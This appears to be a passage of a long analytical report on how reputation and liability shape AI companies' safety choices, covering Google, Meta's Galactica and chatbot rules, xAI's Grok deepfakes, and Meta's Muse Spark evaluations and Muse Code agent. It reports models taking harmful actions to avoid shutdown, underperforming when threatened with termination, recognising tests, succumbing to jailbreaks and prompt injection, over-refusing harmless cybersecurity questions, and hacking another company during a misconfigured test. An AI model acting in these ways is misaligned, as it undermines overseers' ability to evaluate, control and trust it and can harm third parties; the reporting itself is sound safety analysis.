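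The caution didn't last long. Fortune (2023) reported that in February Google told its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, and that some staff complained of a "rushed" effort to launch its chatbot, Bard. Google's name was as valuable as it had been in December, but the company now had much more to lose by waiting. Pichai was still urging speed at the end of 2024, when he told staff that they "need to move faster as a company" (Ma, 2024, *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*). Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, who leads Google Search, told another staff meeting that the company would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", though it would keep testing extensively. By then Google was applying the looser standard to search, the product Dean and Pichai had been anxious to protect.

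The amount of harm Google's caution prevented is hard to estimate. OpenAI gave the public a chatbot that made things up anyway. Google may have used the extra months to improve its own, but people who would have found LaMDA useful went without it, and the formula doesn't count their loss. The harm Google's leaders talked about most, wrong answers under a trusted name, was also fairly mild, though Dean did mention bias and toxicity. A company that delays a chatbot because it says foolish things may have no particular reason to delay one that is accurate and polite but helps people commit fraud.

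### Meta closes the Galactica demo

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a public demo of its own language model, Galactica. The company had trained it on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, and said it could write papers and encyclopedia articles with references. Silicon Republic reported that scientists who tried the demo complained that it produced biased text that looked real but amounted to "pseudo-science". Meta took the demo down after three days.

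Meta paused the demo but did not withdraw the model. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the team's statement, which announced the pause and offered the models to researchers. In July 2026 the weights of the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, were still available from Meta's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model's page there, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, shows 701 downloads in a month and a licence that forbids commercial use. It also warns against using the model in a finished product without safeguards, because the model may invent facts.

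This is close to a test in which the model stays the same and only the chance of blame changes. The weights can produce the same bogus papers as the demo, but a screenshot from a stranger's computer embarrasses Meta much less than one from Meta's own website. The test is imperfect because few people have the hardware to run a model of that size, so closing the demo probably reduced the actual harm as well. But if Meta had been worried mainly about fake science, it could have stopped distributing the weights too. Copies would have survived, but new users would have had more trouble finding one.

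Galactica also casts doubt on Steinberger's picture of large companies. One of its makers said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023) that only eight people had worked on it, far fewer than on other such projects. They were "overstretched" and released a demo of the base model without checks. They anticipated criticism and relied on four disclaimers about false output to address it. Meta's brand was worth billions of dollars, but that made little difference when a small, exhausted team decided to launch.

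### Rules for chatbots that Meta kept private

A more serious failure at Meta became public on 14 August 2025, when Reuters reported on the company's internal rules for its chatbots. Dawn carried the report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The document, of more than 200 pages, told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce false medical information, and write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

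People whose work includes protecting the company's reputation had reviewed and approved the rules, so this was not another case of a small team in a hurry. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Meta had received warnings before the Reuters report. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023, and again after the report. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children only after Reuters asked about the document. The chatbot behavior described in earlier reports could have been blamed on a malfunction, but the document showed what Meta's staff had approved.

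Reputational pressure did force a change here, but it took a leak and a persistent reporter. Even so, Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company had no comment on the one about race.

The rules for celebrities were stricter in one respect. They required the image generator to refuse requests for a naked Taylor Swift outright, and suggested answering a request for a topless Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The document doesn't explain the difference. A fake nude of a famous singer can circulate worldwide within hours, while a child's conversation with a chatbot usually stays private, so a company that mainly feared embarrassment would give more attention to the singer.

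Secrecy is a further problem, because a company can reduce its expected brand loss either by making harm less likely or by making it harder to trace to the company's decisions. Meta declined to give Reuters the updated rules. Willison (2025) found the document's confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because such rulebooks are some of the best available evidence of how these systems should behave. A company that publishes its rules risks a headline about every bad line in them, but outsiders can't find those lines early if the rules stay private.

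Even a well-publicised harm may not deter a company that earns a lot from it. The same reporter, Jeff Horwitz, later obtained documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists that report among the winning work. The projection concerned advertising, not AI, but it suggests how much reputational risk Meta would accept for money.

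### Grok, where outrage did not drive users away

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of a company keeping a permissive product through a scandal. Its chatbot, Grok, runs on xAI's own servers, so the company could have changed it for every user at once. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok let people on Musk's social network X undress strangers in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) reports these figures, along with a 72 per cent rise in average daily downloads of the Grok app in the first 19 days of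 January, compared with the same period in December.

The rise may have had other causes, but customers plainly did not leave in large numbers. That makes sense, because Grok's users were getting what they had asked for. The victims were mostly other people, who had no subscription to cancel. Concern for its brand gives a company more reason to protect customers than strangers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on brands to prevent the misuse of AI.

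xAI retreated in stages. It first limited the feature to paying users, which satisfied nobody. By 15 January it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to The Star's *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk's climbdown* (2026). Nine Reuters reporters then tested what remained possible. As Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) explains, X had announced curbs on Grok's public output, and the chatbot still made such images when reporters told it that the subject did not consent. The security firm Malwarebytes gives the numbers: 45 of 55 prompts succeeded in the first round, and 29 of 43 five days later. In June International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) was still reporting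 explicit material on the platform.

Products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. This is some of the best evidence for the brand argument, since these companies were technically able to make such images and chose not to. But the three also differ from xAI in other ways, including the size of their safety staff. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

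xAI also had plenty to lose. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The SpaceX share-sale filing, quoted by PC Gamer, acknowledged that Grok's more permissive modes might bring lawsuits, "reputational damage" and a backlash from users or advertisers. In The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), the company adds that it might lose access to some markets, as had already happened. Musk had nevertheless said in March that whatever an R-rated film could show, Grok's image generator could make.

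The sums help to explain this. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is about 0.03 per cent of the roughly $1.75 trillion at which it planned to list, a valuation given in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*. The reserve doesn't include lost advertising or goodwill, but investors could easily have treated the whole affair as a minor cost.

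A scandal might even help some companies. French prosecutors told US authorities in March that they suspected Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise the value of his companies before the listing. They have not proved this, and Musk had called their earlier search of X's offices a "political attack". But the suspicion is at least coherent, because Grok's appeal rested partly on having fewer limits than its rivals. A company that sells itself this way may gain customers from a scandal that would badly hurt Google. A company's size is therefore a weaker guide than Steinberger suggests, because the effect of a scandal also depends on what customers like about the company.

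### Does publishing weights let Meta avoid blame?

The formula may give a company a motive to publish weights, since strangers will then commit most of the misuse. While California was considering SB 1047, Jonathan Taplin, a writer and critic of the large technology companies, wrote in The Hill's *Move fast and break things?*, "For Meta, open source AI means taking no responsibility for what goes wrong". He argued that Meta keeps the profits while everyone else bears the risks, and that it gives up even the ability to see what people do with its models.

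One reply is that Meta's name stays on the model. Two US senators blamed the company for LLaMA within months of a leak it had tried to prevent. Anyone can also test open weights and publish the results, so a defect in the model itself is easier to attribute to its developer than a defect in a hosted model, which outsiders can only query remotely. And if Meta had wanted to avoid all blame, it could have kept its models private.

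I think the reply works for defects in a model but much less well for crimes committed with it. If researchers show that a new Llama model will explain how to make a weapon, Meta's name will be in the headline. If a fraudster uses an altered copy to write emails, the victims see only the emails, and even the fraudster's bank may never learn which model wrote them. The licence for Muse Spark Open, the model Meta released in October 2026, makes this imbalance a little worse, because it requires users to credit Muse by name and only law-abiding businesses will comply. So Taplin is right that openness weakens one reason for Meta to be careful, but wrong to say that it removes all responsibility. His charge also doesn't establish Meta's motive, since Meta had commercial reasons for openness, which Zuckerberg had set out himself.

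### Liability where reputation is weak

The law can make a company pay for harm to people who were never its customers. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is trying to use the law this way against xAI. After she criticised Musk and Grok in public, users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. In June 2026 she filed a claim at the High Court in London, alleging misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that in July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop more images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court agrees, a developer could no longer put all the blame on the user.

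Regulators can act sooner than courts. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and xAI announced its main restriction within three days. Other countries were imposing bans at the same time, so the restriction can't be credited to Ofcom alone. The formal process has been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in October without a finding, and Ofcom had by then narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could eventually fine X up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, which would be harder to ignore than bad press.

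MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation covers the social network X but not xAI, and that the Act limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images made with a standalone chatbot. Ofcom may therefore be able to act against an image posted on X but have little power over the same image while it stays in a private chat.

French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X in May, according to Davies (2026), in *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk*. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, because the Digital Services Act already requires X to assess the risks its services create. X filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one of them classed the spread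 of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A duty to report risks, like reputation, depends on someone outside the company discovering what it omitted.

Liability can correct the incentives in only some of the invented cases. The firm that published weights had an expected brand loss of $1 million and refused to buy a $2 million safeguard. If victims could recover their full $300 million from it in 60 per cent of cases, it would expect to lose another $3.6 million. The safeguard would then reduce its expected losses by $2.3 million, so the firm would buy it. In practice victims would have to show which model the fraudster had used and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for a copy someone else had altered. SB 1047 would have extended developers' duties to many such copies, though only for very large models and very severe harms.

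Liability adds no further deterrent in the catastrophe, because the firm has already lost all it has. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court can order it to pay $2 trillion but can't collect more than the firm and its insurers own. Governments that worry about harms of this size have to act before a release, for example by requiring tests or safeguards.

The Grok cases don't settle whether the user or the manufacturer is responsible when an agent does harm. Summer Yue chose OpenClaw, connected it to her mailbox and let it delete messages. But she had told it to wait, and the software dropped that instruction when it shortened the conversation. Steinberger answered worries about misuse by saying that people can hurt themselves with a hammer, and nobody concludes that we should stop making hammers. That is reasonable when a user gives a foolish instruction, but Yue's case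 looks more like a defective hammer, for which we do expect the manufacturer to answer.

OpenClaw, though, was a free project run largely by one man with help from volunteers, so a victim could win a lawsuit and still recover very little. If an agent sold by Meta caused the same harm, Meta would have billions of dollars to pay the damages. Liability would therefore put more pressure on companies that already fear for their brands than on the newcomers who, in Steinberger's account, move first.

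## April to July 2026: Meta withholds the weights of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first large model from Alexandr Wang's superintelligence laboratory. Meta had let anyone download its earlier Llama models, but it withheld the weights of Muse Spark. The model ran on Meta's servers, and people could use it only through the company's apps, apart from a small private trial for developers. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that, after nine months rebuilding its training methods, it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

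Meta had hired Wang from Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal valued at $14 billion, and he had avoided interviews since. He first spoke publicly about the model in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast episode released on 13 May. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, he said Meta had kept Muse Spark closed because it triggered safety checks in biochemistry, cyber-capabilities and loss of control. Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models* reports that he told Bloomberg something similar and added that Meta's open approach no longer suited its most advanced models.

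Meta's own safety report, dated 28 April, doesn't quite match Wang's claim. It rates the model, before safeguards, as high-risk in chemistry and biology but not in cybersecurity or loss of control. Whether Wang exaggerated depends on what counts as triggering a check.

### The rules Meta adopted the day before

On 7 April, one day before the launch, Meta replaced its 2025 policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers three areas of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control, which is new. For the first two, Meta lists disasters and the ways a model might help bring them about, such as finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. For this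 risk, Meta tests whether a model could defeat two existing controls, evaluation before launch and monitoring afterwards, instead of trying to list the disasters that might follow.

A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios, meaning that it would be a material factor. It is critical-risk if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the danger. All other models are "moderate or lower". This standard is stricter than the 2025 policy, in which the word "uniquely" made the top level very hard to reach. But the prescribed responses became softer. For critical models, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds, because the old policy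 also allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

Meta also settled, at least on paper, an old problem with marginal risk, which is that a rival's reckless release can make the next model look safer. Its framework covers only disasters that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so rivals' general-purpose models should not affect the baseline.

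Meta assesses each model twice. Staff usually test a version without safeguards to determine its risk level, then add safeguards and estimate the residual risk. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the level. Wang, the chief AI officer (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*), must approve a launch, and he is also the person Meta hired to catch up with its rivals. Employees can report violations anonymously and the board oversees compliance, but no outsider can block a launch.

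The framework allows open releases but requires harder tests for them. Meta assumes that attackers can only send requests to a hosted model, but that they can also continue training a model with open weights. Before releasing weights, it promises to train the model on dangerous tasks itself, to estimate how well anyone could make it perform them. OpenAI had done much the same with gpt-oss.

### What Muse Spark knew about weapons

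Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests behind the "high" rating. Some measured knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on practical questions about virology experiments and 55.7 per cent on work with dangerous human pathogens, well above the experts' scores. It found the errors in 87.3 per cent of the altered laboratory procedures it attempted. It scored 54.1 out of 100 on a computing task that involved disguising DNA sequences so that DNA synthesis companies would not recognise them.

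Such results are hard to interpret, since a good assistant for biology students would need many of the same skills. Meta therefore worked with the firm Faculty on 44 tasks taken from the steps where real attackers tend to get stuck. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it averaged at least half the points, and "likely enabling" if it averaged at least 70 per cent. It ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name.

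| Tasks at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark without safeguards | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Making and delivering chemical weapons | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Making and delivering biological weapons | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning, secrecy and escape | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

(The text of the report gives 53 per cent for biological weapons, which isn't possible with 16 tasks.)

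The tests could have understated or overstated how much the model would help an attacker. The model had no internet access or other tools, so a real user might have got more from it. But Meta's experts could not agree on which mistakes would ruin an attack, so the scores don't account for them, and an answer could pass despite containing one. The best open-weight model also marked all the answers, including its own. Meta concluded only that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack, and a separate group of consultants who read some of the answers agreed that the model might lower the barriers to one.

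The comparison weakens the case for withholding the weights more than Meta acknowledges. Anyone, including the attacker Meta was worried about, could already download a model that did about as well on the biological tasks and only slightly worse on the chemical ones. By the method of Kapoor and colleagues, publishing Muse Spark's weights would probably have added little danger in biology, though Meta's new rules make that irrelevant.

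### Safeguards that stay on the servers

Meta says it lowered the rating from "high" to "moderate or lower" with several layers of protection, but it does not describe all of them for fear of helping people get round them. Judging by where they operate, few of the ones it does describe would still work after someone downloaded the model.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|
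| Training to refuse dangerous requests | In the weights | Still there, until someone removes it by fine-tuning |
| Systems that block dangerous answers | Meta's servers | Gone, unless the new host adds its own |
| Measures to deter people who keep trying | Meta's servers | Gone |
| Analysis of each user's behaviour over time | Meta's servers | Gone |

With all safeguards switched on, Meta AI refused 98.0 per cent of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 biology prompts, and 99.4 per cent of requests about chemical weapons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 60 per cent of the BioTIER requests. Meta then tried five standard tricks, such as hiding a request in a poem, and Meta AI still refused at least 92 per cent of the biology prompts with each one. The framework requires a refusal rate of only 80 per cent without tricks and 40 per cent with them, so a system that complied with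 most disguised requests could have passed. The five tricks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker changes tactics after each refusal. Meta lists adaptive tests for chemistry and biology as future work. In its tests of general harmful requests, an attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time.

A refusal rate of 98 per cent offers much less protection when users can keep retrying. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 50 times then has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the probability falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. A provider can enforce that limit when the model runs on its servers, but nobody counts the attempts when it runs on a private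 computer.

Meta tested Muse Spark with and without its server-side protections on 852 scenarios written by the firm Charlemagne Labs, in which a model has to talk a sceptical victim into something harmful, such as installing software. Muse Spark alone complied with 68.8 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent or less inside Meta AI. The protections made no such difference to requests for the most serious cyberattacks, where Muse Spark alone complied with only 0.2 per cent and Meta AI with slightly more.

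The same model can therefore pass as a hosted product and fail as a download without inconsistency, because the residual risk depends on which safeguards remain. Most of the safeguards Meta counted on would be lost in a download. Only refusal training would remain, and researchers had removed that cheaply from Llama 2.

Meta did not report testing Muse Spark for open release, so strictly speaking the model did not fail such a test. In its April report, Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning because users did not have the weights. It also postponed its full assessment of whether the model could help people develop entirely new biological weapons, because outside developers could not yet connect it to specialist tools. The published evidence shows that Meta had not cleared Muse Spark for download and had strong reasons to expect trouble. It doesn't show how dangerous a retrained copy would have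 been, or whether Meta could have made a safer version by filtering the training data.

### Why Wang could mention hacking and loss of control

The framework requires harder tests for any model that solves at least 75 per cent of simple hacking puzzles in any category within ten attempts. Muse Spark passed that threshold, solving 79.0 per cent of Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and 86.4 per cent of a larger collection. In the harder tests, the security firm Irregular found that it could complete 19 of 27 separate steps of an attack but none of ten full attacks across several machines. It gained a first foothold in only three of the ten and never moved on to another machine. Meta rated the risk moderate.

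The results for loss of control were similar. One early check is whether a model can deliberately do badly on a chosen subject, which would let it hide a dangerous ability from its testers. When Meta told Muse Spark to do this, its scores in chemistry and biology fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed. A simple monitor that read its reasoning caught more than 90 per cent of these cases. Muse Spark also seemed too weak to speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to test the results. It won a medal in 15.8 per cent of a set of machine-learning competitions, below the 60 per cent that Meta would consider worrying.

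Wang's statement is therefore defensible if he meant that Muse Spark had triggered further testing in all three areas. But listeners may well have understood him to mean that it had been found dangerous in all three, which Meta did not conclude.

Some loss-of-control results were more worrying than the rating suggested. In simulated work settings that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance to avoid a shutdown, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. The framework gives 50 per cent as an example of the most Meta would accept from a more capable model, which is a generous limit. Meta also told the model that earlier versions had been terminated for showing too much expertise, but did not ask it to underperform. Its scores then dropped by about 4 per cent on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six sets of questions.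 Meta says in its summary that such behaviour "does not significantly surface" under pressure, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

### A model that recognises tests

All these results depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In Meta's own checks, the model's output expressed a suspicion of being tested in 19.8 per cent of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0 per cent from Meta's private ones. Some of the public material may have been in the model's training data.

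Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. Meta found that it did in three of the 20 evaluations it checked, none of which measured dangerous abilities or determined whether the model launched. Apollo's results could not show whether the model had deliberately underperformed because it knew it was being tested. Meta's method also detects suspicion only when the model writes it down, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without saying so.

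The finding casts much more doubt on the reassuring results than on the high-risk rating in chemistry and biology. A model that hides its abilities will look less dangerous in tests than it is, yet Muse Spark was still rated high-risk in those fields, where it mentioned tests in at most 2.1 per cent of samples. The main reason for withholding the weights therefore stands. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use, and Apollo had found the high rates in tests of conduct rather than knowledge.

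### Muse Spark 1.1 gets tools

On 9 July Meta released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, and offered it to outside developers through an API, but kept the weights private. Developers could now write the system prompt, connect the model to tools and build their own agents.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) added cybersecurity to the areas where Meta could not rule out a high risk before safeguards. The model solved 92.9 per cent of the Cybench puzzles at the first attempt, up from 65.4 per cent for the earlier version. It completed one of Irregular's ten full attacks, though only once in 20 tries. In four of the ten, it got beyond its first foothold, which the earlier version had never done. It still lagged well behind the leaders at turning a known flaw into a working attack, with 5 successes in 869 tasks, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two companies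 tested under different conditions.

The developer's instructions also gave attackers a new way to tell the model that its usual rules do not apply. Meta tried this and other attacks on the model alone and on the complete service.

| Attempts to get help with cyberattacks | Success against the model alone | Success against the complete service |
|---|---|---|
| Chat requests with hostile developer instructions | 5.7% | 2.8% |
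| Most serious requests, reworded until one works | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Poly-Guard Bench, conversations of up to ten turns | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| RedCode, conversations of up to ten turns | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Server-side protections halved the attackers' success in some tests and made no difference in another, so in July most refusals came from the model itself. This was more encouraging for a possible open release than the social-engineering results in April. But the attackers in these tests could only send text. They could not retrain the model, which is the first thing a determined attacker would try after downloading the weights.

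Muse Spark 1.1 had also become safer to build agents on. In a standard test of prompt injection, hidden instructions succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time, down from 11.9 per cent, and harmful actions in the tempting work settings fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent. Meta had tested the injections without any protection outside the model, and it advised developers to restrict the agent's tools and isolate it from other systems. Much of the finished product's safety therefore depended on whoever built the harness. Meta rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas. That judgement looked less secure in August, when news broke that the model had hacked another company.

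### Safety or money?

Particle.news connects the closed model to Meta's pursuit of paid AI products, which is a plausible explanation. Giving weights away had cost Meta little while it sold no model of its own. By July it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 and, according to the technology journalist Kantrowitz, promising competitive results at a lower cost than its rivals. Anyone with the weights could have sold access to the same model for less.

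A weaker explanation is that Meta was protecting a technical lead. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz that the company was renting models from some of its competitors, and Wang admitted that Muse Spark trailed them at coding. Meta may still have wanted to protect its more efficient way of building models, since published weights reveal a model's design, though not everything about how it was trained.

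Meta documented the danger at length, paid outside experts to look for it and reported results that embarrassed the company, all of which supports the safety explanation. Wang also told Bloomberg that warnings about biological risk had appeared early in training. If so, safety could have shaped the decision from the start, but outsiders cannot confirm that timing from results for the finished model. Meta published its report 20 days after launching Muse Spark, and until then outsiders could not check anything.

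The missing fine-tuning test counts somewhat against Meta. If Meta had badly wanted to publish the weights and held back only because of the danger, it would have had good reason to find out how dangerous a retrained copy was and whether it could fix the problem. OpenAI had measured the danger of retraining its own model a year earlier. Meta instead put its effort into making the hosted version safe. This suggests that it had already decided to sell Muse Spark as a service, and that the "high" rating gave it a sound reason not to reconsider.

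Safety was probably a sufficient reason to withhold these weights in April, but not necessarily Meta's main one. Publishing them would have increased the safety risk, the chance of a scandal and the loss of revenue, so the decision doesn't show which of the three Meta cared about most. Meta's release of a weaker model's weights in October is slightly better evidence of its priorities.

Developers had grounds for complaint whatever the motive. Those who had built on Llama could not modify Muse Spark. Ben Brooks's warning about renting essential tools from a few companies now applied to Meta, which used to make a similar argument. The safeguards also hindered legitimate work. In its default mode, Meta AI refused 30.3 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11.0 per cent for Muse Spark without the extra protection. Version 1.1 reduced the refusal rate to 5.7 per cent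 on Meta's test, still more than four times that of GPT-5.5. Without the weights, a security firm could not train the model to refuse fewer of its staff's harmless questions.

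## August to December 2026: Meta's coding agent and personal agent

On 5 August 2026 Meta launched Muse Code, an agent that writes and edits software. The same day, it confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. A month later it released Muse, an agent for email, shopping and other personal errands. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox had embarrassed Meta even though OpenClaw was someone else's product, and a similar accident could now involve one of Meta's own agents.

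### What Muse Code may do by default

Programmers run Muse Code in a terminal, the window where they type commands. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) reports that Meta released it as a beta for macOS and Linux, and that it can plan a change to a large program, write the code and check the result. Muse Code launched with Muse Spark 1.2, an update of the model Meta had kept closed in April. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), Meta trained the model together with Muse Code so that the model would perform best there.

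Meta's documentation, quoted in eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code review*, describes an agent that works "with approvals and an OS sandbox on from the first run". A sandbox limits the files and connections a program can use, and the operating system enforces those limits whatever the model outputs. The slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxes, which determine what the agent can touch, from approvals, which determine when it must ask. For example, hidden text in a project file might trick the model into issuing a command to copy the user's private documents. A user who reads the approval request can refuse it, but a sandbox limited to the project folder would block the command even if nobody reviewed it.

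For big jobs, Muse Code divides the work among several subagents, each with its own copy of the project's files. According to SiliconANGLE, Zuckerberg said that "your working copy is never touched" and that in one test the agents built six features for a game at once without collisions. Separate copies keep the agents from interfering with each other's edits, but they don't stop a command from reaching the rest of the computer, so the sandbox is still necessary. Muse Code also logs what its agents do. eesel AI, which sells customer service agents, objects that a log only explains a failure afterwards. It prefers to simulate an agent's behaviour on past cases before deciding what the agent may touch.

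A user can switch off both protections by starting the program with `--yolo` ("you only live once"). E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, tells customers to use this option when they run Muse Code unattended, because its sandbox already separates the agent from the customer's computer. This is reasonable, but E2B warns that its sandboxes can reach the open internet by default, so customers have to restrict outgoing traffic themselves. Using the same option on an ordinary laptop gives the agent roughly the freedom OpenClaw has by default.

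The two best-known rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can also run without approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex starts with network access off and runs in a sandbox that usually covers only the current project. Claude Code's documentation describes a sandbox that users set up with a command, after which they can let sandboxed commands run without prompts or keep the usual prompts. A Chinese-language guide from Tenten University lists the option in each product that removes these protections.

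| Agent | Sandbox | Approvals | Option that removes protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Code | On from the first run | On from the first run | `--yolo` removes both |
| Codex | On in the default mode, with the network off | A policy sets when it must ask | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes both |
| Claude Code | The user sets it up | Regular prompts, unless the user chooses a more automatic mode | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` skips the prompts |

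Muse Code's defaults therefore look about as strict as Codex's, and stricter than Claude Code's because its sandbox is on from the start. Meta compares slightly less well on naming, since it gave its option a joke name while its rivals put the word "dangerously" in theirs.

### A discount for sharing data with Meta

Developers pay for Muse Spark by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Meta sells the same model at two prices, and the lower one is for customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. Willison compared both with the prices of rival models:

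| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2, standard | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |

A coding agent usually reads much more than it writes, because the harness keeps sending the model the conversation so far and the files it needs. A job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $16.75 at the standard price and $1.20 at the contributor price. Meta kept both prices when it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, according to Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*. He compares the offer to free consumer software, which people get in exchange for their data, and contrasts it with business software, whose buyers have long expected privacy.

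The data may be very valuable to Meta, which had trained Muse Spark to work in this particular harness. Records of developers using the harness on real projects are probably just what Meta needs to train the next version.

However, the developer who accepts the discount may not own the code. Channel Insider's *Meta Launches Muse Code as Low-Cost Rival to Claude Code and Codex* warns that firms working for clients may have to pay the standard price or get each client's approval. Subscribers can also miss the choice more easily than customers who pay by the token, who have to select the contributor model by name. According to Amplifying's *Muse Code*, an unofficial profile, subscriptions start in contributor mode, and turning it off protects only future content. A sandbox doesn't keep the code from Meta, because the harness sends it there in normal use.

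### What Meta confirmed about the breach

On the day Muse Code appeared, The Information reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta confirmed the outline of the report, but not everything its sources had said. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) gives both accounts.

| Question | Meta's statement | The Information's sources |
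|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | "One of our models" | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| How did it reach the internet? | Irregular, the outside tester, misconfigured the test | Someone made an error in setting up the sandbox |
| What did it do? | It exploited a security flaw in a third-party service | It breached a company and changed its internal systems |

CNN's report, quoted by Willison (2026), refers to "Meta's Muse Spark model" without a version number. According to the AI Incident Database, Meta had not confirmed that it was version 1.1. Meta also did not name the victim or say whether the attack had exposed any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

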